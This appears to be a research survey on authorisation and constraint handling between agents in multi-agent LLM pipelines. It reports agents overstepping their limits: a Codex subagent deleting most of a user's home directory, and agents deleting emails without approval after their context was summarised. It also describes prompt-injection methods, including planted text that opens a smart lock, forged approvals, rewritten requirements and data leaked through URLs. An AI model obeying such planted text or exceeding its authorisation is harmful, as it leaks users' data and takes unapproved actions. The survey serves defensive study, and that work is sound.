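In one experiment, executing agents received claims with invalid proofs. On tasks where the claim was false, Llama 4 Maverick requested the action anyway in 54.2% of trials and Nemotron 3 Super in 52.1%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude Sonnet 5. The tool carried out none of these requests because it is built to reject every invalid proof. Developers should record requests and completed actions separately, because a test that counted only completed actions would make all four models look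 equally careful.

The route a message took made little difference by itself. When Zhu and colleagues kept the final message the same and varied its route, none of 27 comparisons showed an effect of at least ten percentage points, their threshold. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, ten of the 27 comparisons met that threshold, although the effects differed between models. So a specification that only limits which agents may talk to each other leaves much of the problem unaddressed.

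Evidence of who sent a message didn't help models tell true claims from false ones. In a study of 24 tasks, an authenticated message from an agent with delegated authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the action when the message's claim was false, and the increase was similar when it was true. In a later experiment, information about the sender's identity alone had no consistent effect.

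The tasks were synthetic, and not every experiment included every model. Stricter approval may also prevent justified actions. Under the two-of-three rule in one study, Claude chose the action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified.

### A compromised reviewer in a four-agent pipeline

Many multi-agent systems use one agent to review what another proposes. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when the review fails. Their pipeline has four roles:

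- **Supervisor:** ordinary code that passes each task to the others in a fixed order
- **Researcher:** an LLM that retrieves a document and summarises it
- **Validator:** an LLM that approves or rejects the proposed action
- **Executor:** the only component that can change the data, a table of 1,000 email records from the company Enron

The 60 tasks cover 13 kinds of action. The researchers labelled 36 tasks safe and 24 unsafe. They used the same open model, Gemma 4 31B, for both LLM roles and ran every task three times in each main condition.

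In the first attack, which the paper calls memory poisoning, a compromised routine replaces the Validator and forges an approval. In the second, the Researcher retrieves a document that falsely says the task has already passed review, and the Validator reads the summary without information about its source.

The defence adds two checks before the Executor acts. The approval must come with a signed token, a digital permit that can be used once, for one task. A separate program, the policy check, must also confirm that the action is permitted, without reading the retrieved document or relying on the Validator's assessment.

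| Attack | Checks before execution | Unsafe tasks executed | Unsafe tasks where review failed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | Token and policy | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | Token and policy | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With the checks on, the compromised Validator still approved every unsafe task, but the Executor carried out none of them. If Safin and colleagues had measured only executed actions, they could have concluded that the attack on the Validator had failed.

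Several of these figures follow from the design. Review failed in 100% of the memory-poisoning trials because the attack replaces the reviewer without calling the model. The policy check in the main test used the same safety labels that the researchers used for scoring, so its 0% shows only that the Executor obeyed the policy. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a handwritten list of the data that each kind of action may touch, which didn't use the labels. The list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks and again let no unsafe action through. The same team wrote both the tasks and the list, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with an independently written list.

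The forged document never caused an unsafe action, even without the checks. Instead, it made the Validator more cautious, leading it to reject about half of the legitimate tasks. The token and policy checks apply only after the Validator approves something, so they can't have caused these rejections. The fall from 59.3% to 49.1% is probably chance variation in the model's judgment.

An Observer, a further call to the same model, can remove claims of prior approval from the Researcher's summary. Adding it reduced the share of safe tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. With the suspicious claim gone, the Validator also wrongly approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy check stopped them all. The forged claim was conspicuous, so a subtler one might get past both the Observer and the Validator more often.

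### A signature doesn't grant permission

Safin and colleagues then gave the memory-poisoning attacker the secret key that signs the tokens, and tested the two checks separately. With tokens alone, the result was the same as with no defence, because the attacker could sign a valid token for any action. With the policy check alone, the Executor carried out no unsafe action. They ran this comparison only once, on the 60 tasks, but the token result follows from how signatures work, since a signature proves only that someone with the key approved an action and not that the action is allowed.

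Tokens still help against attackers who lack the key. They can prevent forged approvals, and they stop an agent from reusing an old approval or applying it to another task. The experiment didn't measure these benefits.

In this pipeline, the policy check could identify every unsafe task from the kind of action and the data involved, but for the airline's fee waiver it would also have to look up whether the customer qualifies. Zhu and colleagues found a similar limit with signatures when a valid proof from compromised signers got a false claim past the payment tool.

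### SEAgent: following the path between agents

Another approach is to record how information reached the agent requesting an action. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which builds a graph of the messages and results passed between users, agents, tools and databases during each run. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path that led to the call against a set of rules.

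The rules rely on labels that the developer assigns in advance. Tools have labels for what they act on, what they do, how sensitive they are, and whether their results are trustworthy or private. Agents have a label for whether they come from a verified source. In simplified form, the main rule for several agents is:

deny if agent A → … → tool B, where A is unverified and B is more than minimally sensitive

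The dots can stand for any number of intermediate steps. In Ji and colleagues' example, a user installs a web-browsing agent from an outside developer, and hidden instructions in that agent make it ask the user's smart-lock agent to open the front door. The browsing agent can't operate the lock, but the lock agent can, and without SEAgent it complies. SEAgent blocks the call because the path begins at an unverified agent.

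A similar rule applies when a verified agent reads hostile content. If a text message leads the messaging agent to ask the settings agent to uninstall an app, the request's path starts at the message. This is true even if neither agent notices the attack and the request is reworded along the way.

SEAgent stopped every attack on two standard benchmarks, including AgentDojo, where 39% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. But Ji and colleagues ran those tests on single agents and demonstrated the defence with several agents only in the smart-lock case. Their usability test with several agents left out the labels and rules, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work the rules would block.

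SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids, and its labels stay the same during a run. In a single-agent test, it blocked two legitimate tasks after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so an attacker's edit would then pass the same check.

### A leak with no attacker

Hand-offs can also go wrong when everyone involved is honest. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated an employee who asks an assistant an ordinary planning question. The assistant can only look people up in a public directory, so it asks a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist can read a colleague's full record, including details the employee has no right to see.

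Restricted details reached the employee in 70 of 90 runs, and at least once with each of the ten models. The specialist could ask who the employee was and what they were allowed to see, but it never did. It disclosed restricted details in 73 runs, and the assistant passed them on in all but three of those.

Ma and colleagues deliberately chose a risky set-up in which the specialist's instructions favoured complete answers and its database didn't restrict access to individual fields. The 78% rate therefore doesn't predict what would happen in a typical company, but it shows that reading access alone can create the problem.

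The remedy was to send the employee's verified permissions along with the question. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted details reached the employee, and the assistant still gave a relevant answer every time. The relevance test was lenient, since an answer needed only one expected keyword to pass.

This remedy wouldn't have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because the agents were already using the permissions of the person who made the request, an administrator. Carrying permissions forward protects data from a requester who isn't entitled to it, but it doesn't show whether the requester wanted the action. To determine that, the system has to identify whose text prompted the action.

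### Passing on less authority

The permissions that go with a task can also become narrower at each step. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, give every agent a grant that lists its purpose, the data it may use, the operations it may perform and the destinations it may send to. An agent can pass a grant to another only if the new grant stays within its own:

- purpose(new) falls within purpose(old)
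- data(new) ⊆ data(old)
- operations(new) ⊆ operations(old)
- destinations(new) ⊆ destinations(old)
- depth(new) < depth(old)

Depth limits how many more times agents can pass the task on. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant that came from it, so an agent that starts late can't act on a task the user has withdrawn.

In one example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and asks a second agent to format the summary. The second agent is authorised to send text only to the user. If the contract contains an instruction to send its terms to an outside address, the second agent may try to obey, but it isn't authorised to send text there.

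In 45 attacked runs with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, grants reduced the leak rate from 84% to 20%, and the agents completed all 45 matching tasks when there was no attack. The nine remaining leaks all came from code review, where the agent's job was to post a public comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that checks like this one, which ignore a message's content, cannot prevent such leaks, because they must treat a harmless comment and a secret the same way whenever the sender, purpose, data labels and destination match. The developer also has to inspect the content or have a person approve it.

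The first grant matters most because all the others depend on it. In tests, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded when that grant included one unnecessary outside destination. *CAPMAS* (2026) notes that allowing permissions only to narrow doesn't determine which permissions a request needed in the first place.

*CAPMAS* proposes a stricter rule that agents may use only the permissions that every participant in the chain has. This would prevent the leak in Ma and colleagues' test, but taken literally it would also make the specialist useless, because the assistant can't read any records itself. Limiting the specialist to what the employee may see is more practical.

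### What agent frameworks provide

A developer who uses a popular framework shouldn't assume that it includes any of these controls. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, list eight requirements for safe delegation and check whether four widely used systems meet them by default. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are toolkits for building agents, and the fourth is MCP's authorisation standard:

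| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a person | No | Partly |
| Each hand-off can only narrow authority | No | No |
| A stolen credential doesn't work elsewhere | No | Partly |
| Credentials expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly |
| Cancelled authority stops working promptly | No | Partly |
| Records link every privileged action to its chain of delegation | No | No |
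| Code outside the model makes the decision | No | Partly |

They ran a test in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification, so the evidence isn't equally strong for all four. A second table in the paper rates MCP differently on key changes, cancellation and records. The main finding still seems sound, and a separate audit they cite reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. None of the three toolkits claims to be an authorisation system. Safin and colleagues built their pipeline in LangGraph and had to add both checks themselves.

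Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that issues narrower credentials at each hand-off and checks every tool call. In a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised agent could perform all of them with an ordinary shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. This reduction follows from the design, because the broker allows exactly the actions in the agent's task. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product based on the same principles.

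### When a hand-off needs its own rules

These cases support two conditions, and either is enough to require a specification for the hand-off.

**The receiving agent has authority that the sending agent, or the person it acts for, lacks.** This problem arose in Ma and colleagues' test without any attack or changes to data. The specification has to state whose permissions apply. The application, not the sending agent, has to supply that person's verified identity, as it does with the airline customer's ID.

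**When the sender has read untrusted content and the receiver can take a consequential action**, as happened at ServiceNow, the specification must keep the untrusted label on anything the sender writes. It must also state what else has to authorise the action, such as the user's own request or a fact in a database. Another agent's approval isn't enough if that agent read the same content.

The second condition can apply even when both agents have the same tools. Suppose two agents can both send email, and one passes the other a summary of a stranger's message. The hand-off adds no authority, but if the first agent leaves out the label, the second agent's email looks as though only trusted text had influenced it. A single agent would have kept the label in its context.

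Now suppose the two agents have equal access and can't take any consequential action. At the airline, one agent might search the public help pages while the other turns the results into a reply, and neither can see customer records. A customer can put misleading text in a question, and the first agent may pass it on. The worst result is a bad answer to the same customer, which a single agent could also have given. A rule about who authorised the hand-off would prevent nothing, so the developer can reasonably leave it out. Errors in the hand-off can still matter. *MasDrift* (2026) warns that a task can be passed on without its limits.

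Giving both agents the same access isn't sufficient if they can see more than the customer can. If both could read every passenger's bookings, the reply could disclose other passengers' bookings to the customer. The airline would then need to limit what the reply may contain, whether it used one agent or two.

The exemption also ends as soon as either agent gets a more powerful tool. If the airline lets the second agent issue vouchers, that agent has authority the first one lacks and still acts on summaries of what customers wrote. Both conditions then apply, although the messages between the agents look the same as before.

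## Do the user's requirements survive a hand-off?

A company's travel manager asks an agent to rebook a colleague on a Friday flight and adds, "If the ticket costs more than $300, it must be refundable." The agent divides the work among three others. One chooses the flight, another chooses the fare type, and the third combines their choices and makes the booking. Only the first agent has seen the manager's message, so the others learn of the refund condition only if the first agent passes it on correctly and nobody changes it along the way. An authorisation token or a general policy check wouldn't help, because the company usually allows non-refundable tickets.

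Loss occurs when an agent leaves the condition out of a summary or softens it to a preference, which can happen without an attacker. Tampering occurs when someone changes the condition on purpose, perhaps by raising $300 to $3,000. Dana may end up with the same expensive non-refundable ticket either way, but *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the remedies differ. Giving the condition its own field makes it harder to drop but does not prevent forgery. A digital signature exposes a forgery but does not restore requirements that were already missing when the software signed the list.

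### Limits that disappear without an attacker

Summaries tend to keep facts and drop the limits on their use. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios, including one about scheduling around a private appointment, and had three models summarise them for another agent. When a summary could have only 25 words, the models completely dropped between 25% and 39% of the restrictions, such as "for the coordinator only", but dropped none of the facts the next agent needed.

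The wording of a restriction also matters. In 48 tests with GPT-5-mini, the next agent disclosed the private detail every time when there was no restriction, 44 times when the text advised discretion, and 8 times when the text plainly said the detail was confidential.

A requirement can also stay in the text but no longer be treated as binding, which *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls constraint drift. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer finds that a file lacks the security approval it needs before anyone sends it outside the company. The hand-off describes the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the file.

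In their tests, hand-offs that left the next agent to sort out the approval weakened the requirement 76.7% of the time, and the next agent chose the forbidden action in 60.8% of runs. Repeated summarising weakened 97.2% of requirements, but the next agent chose the forbidden action less often, in 31.9% of runs. Neither problem occurred when the hand-off carried the requirement unchanged. These rates don't predict ordinary use, because the researchers set up each hand-off to encourage a particular kind of weakening and had the next agent treat caveats alone as no reason to stop.

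A single agent can lose a user's limit in the same way when its context fills up and the software replaces the conversation with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for approval before deleting any. It deleted nothing before the summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction.

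### More agents, more loss?

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, compared three designs on the checks a bank makes on its customers. They counted how often a fact that mattered to the bank's policy, once an agent had found it, failed to reach the agent that had to act on it:

| Design | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Fixed pipeline of three agents | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
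| Orchestrator that delegates to subagents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The bank failed to investigate when the lost fact was the hidden owner of a company, and it investigated a customer it should have cleared when the lost fact was evidence that the customer merely shared a politician's name.

The figures for one agent are zero by design, because there is no hand-off at which to lose a requirement. The other figures come from few cases, and the scoring looked for particular terms, so it may have counted some paraphrases as losses. The models also completed only 8 of 596 runs correctly. The gap between the models suggests that a better model loses far fewer requirements.

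*MasDrift* is a larger test, with 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. The rate was 2.7% with one level of supervising agents and 19.8% with three. Networks of equal agents stayed below 1%, so the number of agents alone doesn't explain the problem, although these networks finished fewer tasks.

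*MasDrift* also describes a July 2026 incident in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to the agent having full access to the file system, which the request did not authorise. A folder restriction enforced in code would have prevented the damage whether or not the subagent knew about the user's limit.

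Newer models still lose details. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) found that an orchestrating agent failed to pass on a necessary field name in at least 29 of 292 software builds. In one build with Claude Opus 4.8, this meant the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review. These omissions were field names rather than limits on behaviour, but both can be lost in the same way.

### Remedies for loss

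The most direct remedy is to store the user's constraints separately from the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any constraints to a list, which the software then added to each summary. Over 90% of the constraints survived, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries.

Even when the context lists the user's requirements, the model may not follow them. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

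*MasDrift* tested two checks on pending tool calls. The first compared each call with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models tested and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points. The second used a policy that agents passed down the chain and could narrow but not widen. It blocked so much necessary work that completion fell by up to 36.3 points. These results favour keeping the original request available to the enforcement point.

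The list also has to be right. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues labelled each fact with the people allowed to receive it, GPT-5-mini disclosed nothing in 48 tests. When they reversed the labels, it disclosed the private detail in 44. The researchers wrote the correct labels themselves, so a system that has to work them out would do worse. No test included an attacker who changes the list.

### Dana's ticket in three kinds of hand-off

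Chen and colleagues designed a signed list of requirements to deal with both loss and tampering:

1. The first agent copies each mandatory requirement word for word from the request and translates it into a condition that code can test.
2. Code discards any item whose quotation isn't in the request or whose condition isn't valid.
3. Code signs the list with a secret key that no model ever sees.
4. Code checks the signature before the other agents start work, and stops if anyone has changed the list.
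5. Code tests the final decision against every condition. If one fails, the last agent gets a single chance to correct the decision. If it fails again, the system refuses to act.

For Dana's ticket, the hand-offs might look like this:

| | Free text | Structured | Signed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first agent passes on | "Rebook Dana for Friday, refundable if over $300." | `{"id": "R1", "text": "Refundable if over $300"}` | The manager's exact sentence, the condition `price > 300 → refundable = yes`, and a signature |
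| Another agent shortens it to "refundable preferred" | Dana may get a $420 non-refundable ticket | Same | The signature doesn't match, and work stops |
| An attacker changes $300 to $3,000 | Nothing reveals the change | Same | The signature doesn't match, and work stops |
| The last agent ignores the condition | The booking goes through | Same | Code blocks the booking |
| The first agent leaves the condition out | The booking goes through | Same | The booking goes through, with a valid signature |

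### Results with and without an attacker

Chen and colleagues tested these hand-offs with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 48 invented requests about IT access, payments and suppliers. Each request mixed two mandatory requirements with preferences, background sentences and a withdrawn rule. One agent read the request, two others each proposed part of the decision, and a fourth made the final decision.

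The table shows how often the system went ahead with a decision that broke a requirement. The unsigned list has the same quotations, conditions and final test as the signed one:

| Condition | Free text | Structured | Structured, with an LLM checker | Unsigned list | Signed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.5% | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A model shortens the hand-off | 75.0% | 56.2% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
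| An attacker rewrites a requirement in transit | 91.7% | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0% |
| A false tool result tells one agent that a requirement has changed | 75.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| A false tool result tells the last agent that a requirement is optional | 60.4% | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The average violation rate across the three attacks fell from 69.4% with the structured hand-off to 9.0% with the signed list. About half of this fall comes from the rewriting attack, where violations dropped to zero because of how signatures work. The system refused 97.9% of requests under that attack and completed none correctly, so an attacker who can alter messages can still stop the work.

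The rest of the fall comes from testing the final decision, which helped just as much when there was no attack. The test turned many of the wrong decisions into refusals, but it didn't improve the model's decisions. With no attack, the system decided correctly on 43.8% of requests with either the structured hand-off or the signed list.

When the list of requirements was unsigned and an attacker rewrote one, code checked the decision against the forged version, and the system broke a real requirement on 79.2% of requests. Without an attacker, signing the list made no difference to safety.

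Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two more capable models, on 36 of the requests:

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations with no attack, structured | 56.2% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Violations with no attack, signed list | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Violations after rewriting, structured | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Violations after rewriting, signed list | 0% | 0% | 0% |
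| Correct decisions with no attack, structured | 43.8% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Correct decisions with no attack, signed list | 43.8% | 63.9% | 77.8% |

These models rarely lost a requirement in a structured hand-off, so the signed list could prevent few losses. The list also introduced errors, because the first agent sometimes translated a requirement wrongly and code then enforced the mistake. With gpt-oss-20b, the first agent produced no usable list for 8 of the 36 requests.

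Better models still followed forged requirements, which is unsurprising because later agents never see the user's original. In a small test of 12 requests, GPT-5.6-luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, made no errors with structured hand-offs, but it broke the real requirement in 7 of the 12 after an attacker rewrote it. Chen and colleagues didn't test any company's best model.

For a capable model, the case for signing messages between agents depends on whether anyone could alter them along the way. A developer may have little reason to sign if all the agents run inside one program that the developer controls. The case is stronger when messages pass through other companies' agents or shared queues and logs. An encrypted connection protects a message between two services, but not from an intermediary that is allowed to read and forward it.

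### Code or a second model as the checker

In the runs with the signed list, Chen and colleagues also had an LLM judge each decision, giving it the same list and decision as the code. The LLM's judgments did not affect the outcome. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement during the two false-tool-result attacks, the code caught 78.7% and the LLM caught 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions made without an attack, the LLM's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the code's.

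Under attack, the system broke a requirement on an average of 29.2% of requests when an LLM checker decided the outcome using the structured hand-off, compared with 9.0% with the signed list. The LLM checker increased token use by about half. The signed list increased it by a quarter, partly because of the LLM running alongside it.

The comparison favors code because every requirement in these tasks was a simple condition on a few numbers. A program can't test whether a flight is "convenient", so a model or a person still has to check requirements like that. A stronger LLM might also narrow the gap. The other two models made only 4 and 11 wrong decisions, too few for a useful comparison.

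Code missed about a fifth of the violations because the list of requirements it was checking was wrong. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no violation got through under any condition, and the share of correct decisions when there was no attack rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. Most of Qwen3-8B's mistakes in writing the list came from recording preferences as mandatory.

### Text injected before signing

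An attacker can exploit this weakness by influencing the first agent. Suppose the travel manager forwards a supplier's email with the request, and an attacker has planted text in the email saying that the refund rule no longer applies. If this text leads the first agent to leave out the refund condition, code signs the shorter list. Every later check passes, and Dana gets the non-refundable ticket.

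Chen and colleagues simulated this by adding one line to the text the first agent reads. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the agent to omit it. Violations with the signed list rose for all three main models, and every violation came from a list that was already corrupted when code signed it. Requiring exact quotations didn't help, because the attacker's line was part of the text the agent received.

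They then designed further checks to run before signing and applied them to the recorded runs. The most important looks for words such as "must" and "only" in the request, and refuses to sign if a sentence containing one has no valid item on the list. The results were:

| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations with no attack | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Violations after injection, without the extra checks | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |
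| Violations after injection, with the extra checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests the extra checks refused | 45.8% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Correct decisions on legitimate requests, before and after adding the checks | 43.8%, 35.4% | 63.9%, 61.1% | 77.8%, 77.8% |

Of the 22 legitimate requests refused with Qwen3-8B, only 4 would otherwise have ended in a correct decision. Another 7 would have broken a requirement, and the remaining 11 would have ended in a refusal or an error anyway.

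The zeros are a best case because Chen and colleagues took some of the words their checks search for from the attack texts themselves, and they didn't test an attacker who avoids those words. The checks would also miss an item that quotes the right sentence but has a different permitted value in the condition.

They recommend taking requirements only from text that the application knows the user wrote, or having the user confirm the list before signing, though they didn't test user confirmation. In Dana's case, the manager would have one line to read, so a missing refund condition should be easy to spot. An omission would be much harder to notice in a list of dozens of requirements. People may also read such a list more carefully than a permission prompt, as Claude Code's users seem to do with plans.

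### What A2A and AP2 sign

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different developers exchange tasks. Each agent publishes a card describing its identity and abilities. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, developers may sign these cards, and clients should verify any signature. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has altered it since.

The tasks themselves have no such protection. Chen and colleagues point out that A2A defines no integrity fields for messages or for the results that agents return. If the travel agents communicated through A2A, the fare agent could verify the first agent's card and still receive a rewritten refund condition. Developers can add their own protection. For example, Bernstein's *Signed A2A message receipts* describes software that signs a receipt for every message, with a hash of the message's contents. Chen and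 colleagues suggest sending a signed list of requirements as a small extension to the protocol.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases, and signs much more of the user's intent. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed documents, called mandates. The checkout mandate shows that the agent may buy particular items, and the payment mandate shows that it may pay for them. There are two ways to use them:

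- **The user is present:** The user sees the exact purchase and approves it.
- **The user is absent:** The user approves a set of limits in advance. The agent later signs a specific purchase, and the merchant's code checks that the purchase is within the limits.

The second arrangement resembles Chen and colleagues' signed list, with the advantage that the user approves the limits before the agent acts. An LLM can't run the approval screen. Developers can define new kinds of limit, such as "refundable if over $300", if they supply a method for checking them.

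AP2 leaves two parts of Dana's booking uncovered. The first is how the shopping agent works out what the user wants before it drafts the mandates. If the agent has read planted text by then, it may draft the wrong limits, and the user's review is the main chance to catch them. The second is delegation from one shopping agent to another. A merchant can check a purchase against the limits the user approved, but AP2 doesn't ensure that an agent further down the chain receives those limits before it chooses a ticket.

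## When can read-only internal tools do without a specification?

Suppose an airline gives its staff an agent that searches the company handbook. The personnel department writes the handbook, the agent has no other tools, and only the employee who asked sees the answer. Rules for each search would take work to write, would sometimes block a reasonable question, and would probably prevent no harm.

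The general case for exempting tools like this has three premises:

1. Reading changes nothing.
2. If planted text makes an agent read something, nobody suffers until the agent writes or sends something.
3. Code outside the model still checks the writing and sending.

Some research systems already limit their checks to riskier tools. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), which audits how agents handle private data, sorts tools into those that find records, those that return their contents and those that transmit data. It checks only the tools that transmit, on the grounds that only these can leak data. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run computer networks, separates low-risk reads, such as logs, from sensitive ones, such as the network's layout, but its policy check covers only high-impact tools.

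In both systems the agent still has a specification, and only some of its tools are exempt. The handbook agent would have no specification. Because it has no tools that write or send, the third premise does not apply, and the argument depends only on whether reading and answering can do harm by themselves.

### An audit that skips local reads

The most direct evidence comes from *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026). In Shavit's system, an LLM writes a plan from the user's request and the list of available tools before the agent reads anything else. The plan lists the tools the task needs, any arguments the request determines and, where it matters, the order of the calls. Ordinary code then checks each call against the plan.

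In one example, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event and wants their email addresses. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. If the agent follows an instruction planted in the event and tries to send an email, the code blocks the call because sending email isn't in the plan.

The trouble is that plans often leave out a lookup the agent turns out to need. Of 73 legitimate calls that the audit stopped in one round of tests, 32 only read the user's own data. Shavit therefore tried exempting such calls, after sorting AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand:

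- 44 local reads, which look up the user's own mail, calendar, files, chats, travel or bank data
- one external read, `get_webpage`, which fetches a web page
- 24 writes and outward actions

The test used logs from an agent running a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Shavit replayed the logs and worked out which calls the audit would have stopped. The table gives the results for 76 tasks. A flagged call goes to a reviewer, while a blocked call simply fails:

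| Calls the audit checks | Attack success, counted at the first malicious call | Attack success, counted at the harmful step | Ordinary tasks with a blocked call | Ordinary tasks with a blocked or flagged call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 45.7% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 3.3% | 2.0% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| All except local reads | 11.4% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 31.6% |
| Only writes and outward actions | 14.9% | 5.8% | 17.5% | 26.8% |

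Exempt reads affect the two attack columns differently. Suppose planted text makes an agent search the user's mail and then send the results to a stranger. If the audit allows the search but blocks the email, the attack is a success in the first-call count but a failure in the harmful-step count, which skips local reads. The harmful-step count is closer to what a developer cares about, since the stranger received nothing.

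But the harmful-step count excludes local reads, so exempting them could raise it only indirectly, if an exempt read completed a step in the plan and so permitted a later harmful call. The unchanged 2.0% shows that this didn't happen, but it doesn't show that reads are harmless.

The evidence for that is that in nearly all the attacks Shavit labelled, the damage came from a write or an external call. This partly reflects the goals of AgentDojo's attacks, and Shavit acknowledges that an attack that leaked data through reads alone would evade the policy. Shavit also introduced the harmful-step count only after seeing that the exemption changed which call came first, though the paper reports both.

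Exempting `get_webpage` as well as the local reads raised attack success at the harmful step from 2.0% to 5.8%, an increase of 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.8). Misclassifying this one tool out of 69 would have nearly tripled the number of successful attacks.

Exempting local reads benefits users modestly. In the attack columns, a flagged call counts as stopped, so a fair comparison should also count flags on ordinary tasks. Counted this way, the exemption reduced disrupted tasks from 40.4% to 31.6%. A simpler audit with no rules about order did better. Exempting local reads reduced the share of ordinary tasks in which it blocked calls from 16.2% to 8.8%, and 4.3% of attacks succeeded at the harmful step with or without the exemption.

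All these figures describe an old model, and the replay assumes that a blocked agent gives up, when it might find another route. Shavit tried to fix both problems with a live pilot using GPT-5.2. The planted text reached the model in all 20 runs, but the model never followed the instruction. That left nothing for a defence to reduce, so Shavit didn't run the audit live. Twenty failed attempts are too few to establish that GPT-5.2 is safe, because even if the runs were independent, the attack's true success rate could be as high as 14%.

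### What counts as a local read?

Shavit counts reading the user's mail as a local read, but when Ji and colleagues labelled AgentDojo's tools for SEAgent, they marked the one that reads received emails as external, highly sensitive and liable to return untrustworthy text.

Both labels are reasonable. Shavit asked whether the request could carry data out, which a search of the user's own inbox can't do. Ji and colleagues also considered what the search returns, which in an inbox includes text from strangers. A developer who wants to exempt a tool needs to know whether its requests can carry data out and whether its results can include text from outsiders.

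The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has separate hints for whether a tool is read-only (`readOnlyHint`) and whether it deals with outside parties (`openWorldHint`). According to MCP, what counts as "outside" depends on the deployment. It could be anything beyond the company's network or anything beyond a single machine.

A model can do most of the labelling. When Ji and colleagues compared a model's labels with people's for 80 tools from another benchmark, the overall agreement was 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But people labelled a tool that opens a web page in a browser "execute" with moderate sensitivity, while the model labelled it "read" with low sensitivity. An exemption based on the model's label would have covered the kind of tool that raised Shavit's attack rate.

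Knowing that a tool only reads files isn't enough to exempt it from needing a specification, because an agent's inputs may influence how it reads them. A tool that always reads the same file is easier to exempt than one that reads any file the model names. In *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) scanned the code of 67 open-source agent projects and found evidence that an agent's inputs could influence 65% of the operations that read files. Few of these operations are likely to be security holes. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours of various kinds, of which only one met the criteria for a confirmed vulnerability and 20 had protections or limits on their use.

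### Fetching a page can send data

Fetching a web page changes nothing on the user's side, but it sends the requested URL to the site, which usually logs it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that planted text can lead an agent to put private data in the URL, and that the user may never notice because the request happens in the background. The Record describes such an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, in which an email led the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and pass them on through a supposed staff directory. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

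*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how visible such leaks are. The test agent received an ordinary request to summarise a web page that contained planted instructions. It sent data to the attacker's server in 88% of 480 runs, and the summary looked harmless in 95% of the runs that leaked data. In 120 runs with clean pages, it sent the attacker nothing.

The 88% figure is a poor guide to current products because Lan and colleagues used a small open model, gave it minimal instructions and put the secret directly in its context. The 95% figure is more useful, since a developer who inspects only the agent's answers would miss nearly all of these leaks.

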